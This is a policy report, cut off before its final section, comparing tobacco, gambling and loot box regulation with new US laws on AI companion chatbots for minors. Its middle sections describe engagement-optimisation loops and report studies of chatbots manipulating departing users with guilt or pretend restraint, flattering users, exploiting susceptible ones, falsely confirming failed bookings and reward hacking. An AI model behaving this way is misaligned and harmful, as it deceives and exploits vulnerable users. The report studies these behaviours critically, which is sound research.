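# What tobacco, gambling and loot box regulation can teach about AI companion apps for young people

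## The four products and how a rule's success is judged

A companion chatbot is an AI chat system that sustains a personal relationship with its user across conversations. It draws on earlier conversations, keeps up a character, and plays the part of a friend, partner or confidant. The term covers both chatbots sold for this purpose and general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that some people use in the same way. Many users are teenagers. Several families have sued after a child's suicide or self-harm, and California and New York have responded with statutes specifically on companion chatbots.

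Governments have tried for more than a century to keep cigarettes and gambling away from young people, and for most of a decade they have argued over loot boxes, the random-reward purchases in video games. They have used age limits, advertising bans, warnings, spending caps and rules on the product itself, and researchers have since evaluated many of these measures. How much legislators can apply from that record to chatbots depends on how similar the products are and on what counts as success for a rule.

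### Companion chatbots

The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025, according to counts cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026). *Playing Games with My Heart* examines five of the most widely used: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. Replika gives each user a single companion, an animated figure in a room that the user can decorate. The companion has a "diary" that makes it seem to have been busy while the app was closed. Nomi also centres on one relationship, though subscribers can create more companions. On HiWaifu and Linky, users browse a catalogue of characters and chat with whichever they like.

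Character.AI, the best known of the catalogue type, lets people build characters or talk to ones that others have built. Robb, presenting survey work by the American children's media charity Common Sense Media, called it the most popular companion platform among teenagers. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors in November 2025. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that state attorneys general nonetheless count 2.1 million minors' accounts among the platform's more than 21 million American accounts.

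Most of these apps are free to start and charge a subscription for locked features. Some also sell an in-app currency or show advertisements. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat. Linky has a game centre with slot-machine mini-games.

Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in October 2026 made its finances unusually visible. Subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million a month and total revenue at $5.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures from the news site 404 Media. Computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025. The company added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026 but still lost money. In December it chose a buyer for the platform, which will keep running under the new owner, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales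 Auction* (2026). The sale still needed court approval.

Estimates of how many teenagers use companion chatbots depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Its report *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots of any kind and about three in ten teenagers used them every day. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reported that 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the same survey, found that 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

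A much larger figure also circulates, that 72% of American teenagers have used an "AI companion". It comes from a Common Sense Media survey in the spring of 2025. The figure is so high because the survey used a broad definition, which Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) quotes as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". This included ChatGPT and Claude as well as Replika. The survey told respondents to leave out homework helpers, but 72% is still best read as an upper limit. In the same survey, 33% had used such tools for social purposes, including friendship, role-play, emotional support or romance.

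Newer surveys suggest the same. In March 2026, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 about all kinds of AI for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, though only 5% did so daily. No companion app was among the tools they used most. In France, 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI confide in it, according to Galissaire's *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (2026). In the UK, the regulator Ofcom found that 9% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 use chatbots for company or someone to talk to, as reported in Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026).

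These questions differ too much to average the answers. But about one American teenager in ten was using the biggest dedicated companion app in late 2025, and somewhere between a tenth and a third have used some chatbot for companionship. Teenagers probably do much of their confiding in general chatbots, so a law that covers only apps sold as companions would miss it.

### How the older products reached the young

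A loot box is an item in a video game that gives a random reward, and players often pay real money for it. Children came across loot boxes in games they were already playing. *Gaming the system* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues, 2021) cites a count in which 59 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in the UK contained them, nearly all with ratings that allowed 12-year-olds to play. In a 2019 survey, 22.9% of British 11- to 16-year-olds reported having paid for one. Regulators took an interest because loot boxes resemble gambling and because studies repeatedly found that people who spend more on them also report more gambling problems, but they disagreed about what to do. China required companies to publish the odds from May 2017. Belgium's gambling regulator decided in 2018 that loot boxes already counted as gambling and threatened prosecutions, while Britain's concluded that existing law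 did not let it regulate most of them.

Gambling means staking money on an uncertain outcome in the hope of winning more. For a long time, young people encountered it through adults' card games, family lottery tickets and street bookmakers. Seaside arcades came later, and for decades Britain let children play the low-stakes fruit machines in them. Television advertising around sport followed, as did betting apps on phones. Early legislators worried mainly about debt, fraud and public order, but treated children as a special case. An 1892 British act made it an offence to send minors invitations to bet, and a 1906 act set heavier penalties for street bookmakers who dealt with under-16s. American psychiatrists did not add a gambling disorder to their diagnostic manual until 1980.

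Cigarettes became a children's product from the 1880s, once machines could roll them cheaply. Shops sold them in small packs that a boy could afford, often with collectable picture cards inside. Britain introduced its first age limit in 1908, largely because officials feared that smoking stunted boys who would later have to serve as soldiers. The evidence on lung cancer built up in the 1950s, and reports by Britain's Royal College of Physicians in 1962 and the US Surgeon General in 1964 opened the way to printed warnings and broadcast advertising bans. Attention returned to teenagers as it became clear that most adult smokers had started in their teens.

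### What the four have in common, and where they part

All four products form habits. Nicotine acts directly on the brain, while gambling and loot boxes rely on unpredictable rewards. Companion chatbots offer attention, memory and apparent affection, but how these form habits is not yet as well understood. Among young Americans who use AI daily, 42% told Common Sense Media that a month without it would be hard. This hints at a habit, but the figure includes those who would miss AI for homework.

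Heavy users also matter to the sellers of all four products, and the figures for loot boxes are the starkest. Xiao and colleagues report that among mainland Chinese players of one popular game, the top 1% of spenders produced 26.3% of loot box revenue, and the top 10% produced most of it. A tobacco company likewise earns more from a pack-a-day smoker than from an occasional one. Heavy users are less clearly valuable to companion chatbot companies than critics sometimes assume, because the company pays for the computing behind every reply. A subscriber on a flat fee who chats all night may be less profitable than one who chats twice a week. But advertising and in-app purchases bring in money each time the user returns, so a company that depends on them has more reason for engagement optimisation, which means training or selecting a product's behaviour to increase use.

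Young users are the third common element, and the usual ground for stepping in where a government would leave adults alone.

Companion apps also differ clearly from the other three products. A gambler can lose a month's rent in an evening, and a child can empty a parent's account on loot boxes, whereas a companion subscription has a known price, although in-app currency makes the total less predictable. Cigarettes contain a toxic substance that regulators can measure in a laboratory, and one cigarette from a pack is much like the next, whoever smokes it. A chatbot composes a new reply for each user, so an inspector who tries it for an hour has not seen what a lonely 14-year-old sees after three months.

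Companion chatbots may also have benefits. Among the young Americans who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had given them information about where to find mental health support. This doesn't prove that the information helped, but cigarettes offer nothing comparable. Less smoking is always better, down to zero, whereas a fall in companion chatbot use could include some teenagers who have lost something useful. An evaluator who counts only hours would score that loss as a success.

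### How to tell whether a rule worked

A rule's success can be judged at four levels. The first is compliance, or whether companies did what the rule required. The second is exposure, or how often young people come across the product or its advertising. The third is behaviour, such as how many of them smoke, how much they bet, or how long they chat. The fourth is harm, such as illness, debt or distress. In this report, "compliance evidence" means findings about the first level, and "outcome evidence" means findings about behaviour or harm. Compliance evidence is much easier to collect, because a researcher can download a hundred games and check each for a label, while lung cancer takes decades to appear.

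Suppose a law bars under-18s from companion apps and every company complies. A 15-year-old loses her account, and her exposure to the app drops to zero. She then opens a general chatbot and tells it the same things for the same two hours a night. This is displacement, the movement of users to another product or supplier when a rule restricts the first, and it leaves her behaviour unchanged. Even if teenagers' total hours did fall, harm could stay the same, because the fall might come from light users while the few in real trouble carried on.

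A failure low on the ladder also limits what anyone can learn about the steps above it. If companies ignored a rule and teenagers' behaviour did not change, the idea behind the rule has still not been tested.

Showing that a rule caused a change is harder than showing that a change occurred. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who use it less than monthly or never. AI may make children lonely, or lonely children may seek it out, and one survey can't determine which. An experiment could, by randomly assigning children to use a chatbot or not, but governments seldom introduce laws at random. Researchers therefore use natural experiments, which treat a change in law as if it were an experiment, ideally with a comparison group that the law did not affect.

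In an invented example, teenage smoking falls from 20% to 15% after a country passes a law, and from 20% to 17% in a neighbouring country without the law. Researchers would credit the law with only 2 of the 5 percentage points, because the other 3 would probably have come anyway. This method is called difference-in-differences. Researchers using it assume that smoking rates in the two countries would have moved in parallel without the law, which is easier to believe if they did so in earlier years. The method will be harder to use for companion chatbots. If a company responds to one country's law by retraining the model it serves everywhere, teenagers in the neighbouring country get the new model too, and there is no unaffected group left for comparison.

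The difference between the loneliness figures can also be expressed in two ways. The increase from 33% to 54% is 21 percentage points, or 64% in relative terms. Relative changes sound dramatic when the starting point is small. For example, a fall from 2% to 1% is a 50% reduction but only one percentage point.

Many studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who do not. The odds of being lonely are 54/46, or about 1.17, for the daily users and 33/67, or about 0.49, for the others, so the odds ratio is 1.17/0.49, or about 2.4. Daily users are about 1.6 times as likely to be lonely, not 2.4 times. The two ratios are nearly equal when the outcome is rare and differ more as it becomes common. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and one below 1 means that the outcome is less common in the first group.

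These figures come from samples, so careful studies report a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Researchers usually build it so that, if they repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. McClain and colleagues give an overall margin of error of 3.3 points, which applies to shares near one half. For the 12% who had sought emotional support, the margin is about 2 points, so the interval is roughly 10% to 14%. Intervals for a law's effect are read the same way. If an evaluation puts the odds ratio for smoking at 0.8, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.1, the law may have cut smoking substantially or done nothing, and it would take a larger study to tell which.

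## How training for engagement changes a chatbot and its users

The language model behind a chatbot assigns a probability to each possible next word and picks words according to those probabilities, so the same message can get a different reply each time. A company can use this variation by recording which replies keep people talking and favouring similar ones. The chatbot then gradually shifts towards whatever keeps users engaged, without anyone having to decide in advance what that will be.

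### The loop, step by step

The loop starts with the company logging what the user did after each reply, such as writing back, asking for a different answer, tapping a heart, closing the app or returning the next day. The company collects these records automatically, whereas paying people to review replies is slow and expensive.

The company uses the logs to train a reward model, a separate program that scores possible replies. Each training example contains a logged reply, the conversation before it and the user's reaction. After enough examples, the reward model can score a reply that no user has seen yet by estimating how likely the user is to continue or come back.

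The company can use these scores in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot generates N candidate replies and sends only the one with the highest score, without any change to the chatbot itself. The company can instead retrain the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Retraining takes more work upfront, but the chatbot then doesn't have to generate extra replies that will be discarded.

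The last step is a live experiment, usually called an A/B test. The company randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the old one, then compares how much the two groups use the product. If the new version gets more use, the company releases it to everyone, and its conversations become the logs for the next round of training.

Suppose a user writes "I should go to bed", and 5% of the chatbot's candidate replies use guilt, such as "But then I'll be all alone". Suppose also that these replies always score highest, because people in the logs tended to write back after receiving them. If the chatbot writes only one draft, the user gets a guilt-based reply 5% of the time. If it writes four drafts and sends the highest-scoring one, the user gets a guilt-based reply whenever at least one draft uses guilt, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. With 16 drafts, the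 probability is about 56%.

Retraining can compound the effect. If the company trains the chatbot on the winning replies, and the chatbot imitates them perfectly, then 18.5% of its drafts in the next round will use guilt, up from 5%. Picking the best of four again raises the share to 56%, and a third round raises it to 96%. Real training is messier, and guilt would not win every time. But the share can grow without anyone intending the manipulation or even noticing it, because the engineers may see only that conversations have become longer.

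### What companies have disclosed

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, described an early version of this loop in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started from GPT-J, an open language model that is small and dated by today's standards. They trained it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They then used automatic labels to train a reward model, which scores replies. In the simplest version, a reply was labelled engaging if the user answered it. The app sent whichever of four candidate replies scored highest.

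In Chai's live tests, optimizing for engagement lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%. Another test, lasting 30 days, compared three reward models with no reward model, each on its own group of new users. The first model predicted whether the user would continue. It lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention, the share of users still active on day 30, by 12.1%. The second predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another. It lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. The third, which required both, raised retention by 30.3%. These are relative changes, and Chai did not publish the underlying retention rates.

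The reward that lengthened conversations most was therefore the least effective at bringing people back. A company that earns money from each message has reason to choose a different reward from a company that wants subscribers to renew, and their chatbots may end up rather different. Chai stayed with four candidate replies, even though going to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, because each doubling of candidates doubled the computing bill and one extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%.

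A much fuller recent account comes from Meta, which lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. The team's stated goal was to raise engagement, which they measured as breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days in the test period on which a person used the product. Depth is the amount of use among those who used it at all. Seven of the eight post-launch versions raised both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

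Meta's main reward model learned from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Models that predicted user behaviour, such as whether someone would write again within ten minutes, helped choose training examples. Nie and colleagues judged signals from user behaviour too easy to exploit for direct training. For instance, people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common, so a model trained on thumbs-up learns to flatter.

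Meta optimized the twelfth version too strongly for a reward model's scores. On conversations drawn from user traffic, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time, far above the usual range. Yet real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%, and the replies had filled up with emojis. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. Meta's engineers responded with a rule that a new version's replies should score higher than the old one's less than 65% of the time. The rule protects engagement from a faulty measure of it, but protecting users from a chatbot that is hard to leave is a job for the separate safety checks that Meta also ran.

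An earlier Meta experiment used heart reactions, which people gave to only about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the company's general assistant with different weights on a reward model that predicted hearts. In a live test, the version with the greatest weight received 28% more hearts, and its largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It was more cheerful but scored worse on helpfulness. Because users often give hearts as they leave, it also said goodbye more often, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

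Rewarding a chatbot for hearts thus led it to encourage people to leave, whereas rewarding it for the next message creates an incentive to keep them talking. A company's measure of success matters as much as how hard it optimises for it, so an outsider who knows only that a company "trains on user feedback" can't predict which habits will result.

The most detailed comparison of rewards is *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026), from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. The researchers wanted more users to return, partly because people who leave cannot benefit. They trained a model to predict many user behaviours, including agreement, complaints, insight and return visits, and tested ten ways of weighting them on simulated users. Rewarding return visits directly produced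 only about half the predicted gain of a balanced mixture of 26 signals, because it is hard to tell from a single reply whether someone will be back next week. Rewarding only the user's agreement produced 95% of the mixture's predicted gain.

When Zhu and colleagues rewarded user agreement, the simulated users agreed more but wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress. The researchers interpreted this as users disclosing less rather than feeling better. A company that monitored only distress would have counted it as an improvement. When the researchers rewarded long user messages instead, distress rose and the simulated users brooded.

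Slingshot released neither of these versions. It retrained the chatbot on the balanced mixture and tested it live for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share returning after seven days rose by 2.6 percentage points, and users also expressed more insight and positive feeling. A company can evidently train a chatbot for return visits and still take some account of users' welfare. But Slingshot chose the weights by its own judgment, and the test did not measure whether users' depression improved.

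### When the reward is approval

Hearts and thumbs-up measure approval, which is correlated with use. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Training on approval can also make a chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it tends to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines how far training on user feedback can change a chatbot's behavior. The researchers took a small Meta model that had already been through safety training and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users talked to a therapist-like chatbot about temptations such as drugs, and gave it good ratings if it supported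 them in giving in. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another setting, where a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, by giving them background descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users gave sensible feedback. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour mainly in their conversations. Averaging feedback across users offers little protection, because a chatbot that can tell users apart can exploit the susceptible ones without losing approval from the rest.

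To reduce the manipulation, Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training and, separately, used another model to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings, but the filter sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A regulator's test could also miss the problem, because a chatbot may behave normally with an inspector who acts like an ordinary adult.

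The researchers simulated these users and made them susceptible by design. The experiments show that a chatbot will learn through training to find and exploit such feedback if it exists, but they don't show how many real people give it.

A real case followed within months, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

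OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported OpenAI's explanation that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and good results with users in A/B tests outweighed their unease, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These live tests, the last step of the loop, favoured the faulty version because users liked it. OpenAI noticed the problem quickly because so many people complained. A small companion app might not get such a warning, particularly if its users enjoy the flattery.

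### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Users of real apps make remarks much like the hypothetical "I should go to bed." *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined records from three chatbots and found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. The heaviest users therefore give a chatbot the most chances to respond to a farewell.

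The researchers then held 200 conversations on each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, a wellness app. A language model wrote the user's side, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a farewell. Two of the researchers checked each reply to the farewell for emotional manipulation.

"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" found manipulative replies to users' goodbyes in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The widely quoted average of 37.4% covers these five apps. Including Flourish, which produced none, would lower it to about 31%. The replies came after only four exchanges on a new account or in a fresh chat, so the apps behaved this way by default. The figures don't measure how a companion behaves after months with the same user.

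The manipulative replies took six forms. In some, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). In others, it claimed that leaving would hurt it, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In a few, it carried on as if the user had said nothing. Other replies described imaginary force, such as the character grabbing the user by the arm and forbidding them to go.

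To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative ones, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other adults saw a single exchange from a fictional app and answered questions about it, including how likely they would be to stop using the app.

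| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the five apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Imaginary physical restraint | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
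| Claim that leaving hurts the companion | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignoring the farewell | 3.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, apparently because some replies used two tactics. Every tactic in the experiment kept people longer than a neutral goodbye did. The strongest was hinting at something left to say, as in "before you go, I want to say one more thing." It produced the headline figure of "up to 14 times" more messages, but that meant only about three more messages and 82 more seconds. The effect is trivial in a single conversation but might not be for someone who says goodnight to a companion every evening. Nobody has tested whether the tactic still works with repeated use.

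Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. For the other tactics, anger played a part, as people wrote back to object. Enjoyment explained none of the extra use, and neither did guilt, even though some messages were worded to provoke it. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. Three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it, some even when the chatbot pretended to hold them by the arm. Another experiment, with 1,160 adults, found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on much of a relationship.

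The commercial risk to the company depends on the tactic. When the chatbot pretended to restrain the user or claimed to be hurt, people were much more inclined to quit, warn others and think that the company deserved a lawsuit. The hint had none of these effects, although people rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. So the tactic that kept people in the conversation longest also carried the least commercial risk, judging by what people said after reading one exchange. Market pressure may lead companies to drop pretend restraint and claims of hurt, but it gives them little reason to remove the hint.

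### Other places the behaviour can come from

The farewell study does not prove that the apps' manipulation came from engagement optimisation, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open. Two of their results are evidence against that explanation. Chai, whose engagement reward is the best documented, had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that showed any, though the company may have changed its methods since 2023. The hint was by far the most effective tactic but only the fourth most common. If companies had trained their chatbots specifically to prolong conversations after a goodbye, one would expect to see the hint more often.

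A companion's persona can also explain behaviour that looks like a result of engagement training. Its character usually comes from a persona prompt, a written description that the language model receives before the conversation begins. If the prompt describes a jealous boyfriend, a competent model will act jealous when the user leaves, even without engagement training. On catalogue apps, other users write many of these prompts. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes how Character.AI users shape characters with lists of traits and sample dialogue, and edit replies they dislike. One user found that including real quotations made the character "kind of a menace".

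The conversation itself has a similar influence, because language models imitate the text that came before. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them, yet the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They traced the rise to emojis already in the conversations. A clingy exchange may well sustain itself in the same way.

Ordinary training may also teach a chatbot to resist goodbyes. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including scenes in which lovers beg each other to stay and hosts protest that it's early. Chai's further training on novels must have added to this. Companies also teach models a general personality, which is called character training, and disclose little about how they do it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes character training as largely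 unexplored in public research as of mid-2026. Even training on the preferences of paid annotators, with no data on use, seems to contribute to sycophancy.

Finally, some of the pressure comes from features that programmers deliberately built into the app around the chatbot, which didn't require a reward model. Rauh and colleagues found that closing a chat on HiWaifu brings up a pop-up that suggests similar characters. Linky sends users unprompted messages from characters, or possibly people, they have never contacted.

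Outsiders can seldom tell from a chatbot's replies which of these causes is responsible. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to real conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika to infer which reward would best explain how each chatbot responds to vulnerable users. But a chatbot can act as if it were pursuing a reward that no company ever gave it, so finding out what a company trained for requires its records. The cause also affects which remedy would work. A ban on engagement rewards would not affect the jealous boyfriend, while a ban on guilt-tripping departing users would cover him regardless of what caused his behavior.

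### Effects on users

Companion chatbots can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. In one experiment, which ran for a week, the researchers set the conversations at 15 minutes a day. This is good evidence of short-term relief from moderate use.

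Results over longer periods are less favourable. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence.

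The best-known finding from that trial is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not randomise how much people used it, so, as in the Common Sense Media survey of children, the loneliness may have come first. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the results do not show whether four weeks of use was better or worse than none.

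Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the design itself in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking and randomly assigned more than 3,500 people to different settings. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and created the most attachment, while extreme ones put people off. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health. A company that ran A/B tests on this setting would probably choose a moderate level, where attachment is greatest, and could not tell from its usage figures that users were no better off.

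In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, but they also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This helps explain what happened with GPT-4o. If people prefer a chatbot that serves them worse, training on their ratings will make the next version worse for them.

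Heavy use is not always a bad sign. Zhu and colleagues report that people who engage more with Ash also show greater improvement in symptoms of depression. The researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and the association may arise partly because people who are getting better stay while those who are disappointed leave. Still, a support tool can't do much for people who abandon it after a day. Whether an increase in return visits is good for users may therefore depend on the product.

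### What is known about teenagers

All the trials of loneliness, attachment and farewells described here recruited adults. De Freitas and colleagues name adolescents as a priority for future research because many use companions and may be more open to emotional influence. The evidence on minors comes from surveys, a few small experiments and the lawsuits over deaths. The lawsuits describe individual cases in detail but can't show how common such harm is.

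In an experiment reported in *"I am here for you"*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed nearly 300 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot's response to an everyday social problem. One version spoke like a caring friend, and the other made clear that it was a machine and kept to information. Children more often preferred the friendly version, while parents tended to prefer the other. The children who preferred the friendly version reported more stress and anxiety and weaker relationships with family and peers. Participants only read sample conversations, so the study shows which children find such a chatbot attractive, not how using one affects them. But a company that optimised for teenagers' preferences would be guided disproportionately by those who are struggling.

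Young people also report benefits in surveys. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) found that about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to AI for mental health advice, and that more than nine in ten of them had found it helpful. There is reason to be cautious about these ratings, since people also liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. But a teenager who can't get an appointment, or can't face asking a parent for one, may have no realistic alternative to a chatbot.

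The largest worry is that chatbots replace people. Rauh and colleagues cite the 2025 Common Sense Media survey, in which as many as a third of teenagers had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. It is unknown whether those teenagers would otherwise have talked to someone or kept quiet.

A trial could in principle measure how companions affect teenagers by randomly assigning them to different versions of a companion, or to none, and following them for a school year. It would need parents' consent and a plan for teenagers who became distressed, and it would have to be large. If only 2% of users are especially susceptible, as in one of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a trial with 1,000 teenagers would include about 20 of them, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The companies hold records on far more young users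 than that, but they have published work on how to increase use and almost nothing on how that use affected minors.

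## What the new companion chatbot laws require

Legislators have acted without waiting for a trial on teenagers. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that twelve American states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. California and New York have gone furthest, and between them they use most of the tools that governments have tried on cigarettes, gambling and loot boxes.

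### California's first law

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations, so a general assistant can qualify even if nobody markets it as a friend. The definition excludes customer service bots, video game characters that can only talk about the game, and simple smart speakers.

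California's enacted law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might believe otherwise. Companies must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must show every user a notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

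The company has further duties when it knows that a user is a minor. It must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material, and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours during continuous use. A 15-year-old who chats for two hours every night would never see that reminder. It is unclear when a company "knows" a user's age. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that this may depend on what information the company collects, which could give companies a reason not to ask users their age.

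From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The number will be hard to interpret because greater distress, better detection or more users could each increase it.

Legislators dropped two stronger provisions from earlier drafts. According to a California Legislature analysis, one draft addressed rewards given at unpredictable intervals, which gambling and loot boxes rely on, as well as chatbots that encourage more use. Another draft required independent audits, the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The remaining provisions were similar to a New York law that took effect in November 2025. That law also requires crisis referrals and reminders every three hours that the chatbot is not human, the radio station WSHU (2025) reported. It covers adults as well as minors.

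### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in the same week that he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour. These included encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, offering therapy without professional supervision, and having sexual conversations. They also included putting validation of the user above accuracy or safety, and optimising engagement in a way that overrode the other safeguards.

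Newsom warned in his veto message (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto*, 2025) that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. The words "foreseeably capable" create the difficulty, because a language model can produce almost any reply at some rate. If a chatbot encourages disordered eating once in a million replies and sends ten million replies a day, its maker can foresee ten such replies daily, so shutting out minors might be the only sure way to comply. An industry coalition added that ordinary weight-loss advice could count as encouragement if the user had an eating disorder the company didn't know about.

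Supporters replied that the Legislature had already narrowed the bill to companion chatbots and a closed list of the worst behaviours, and that the harms came from companies' design choices. The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, accused Newsom of siding with "Big Tech" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). Character.AI closed its open-ended chat to minors the following month anyway.

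Newsom's objection to the standard was sound, but he did not show that the list was unworkable. California's next law kept most of the list, added to it and changed the standard.

### Adam's Law

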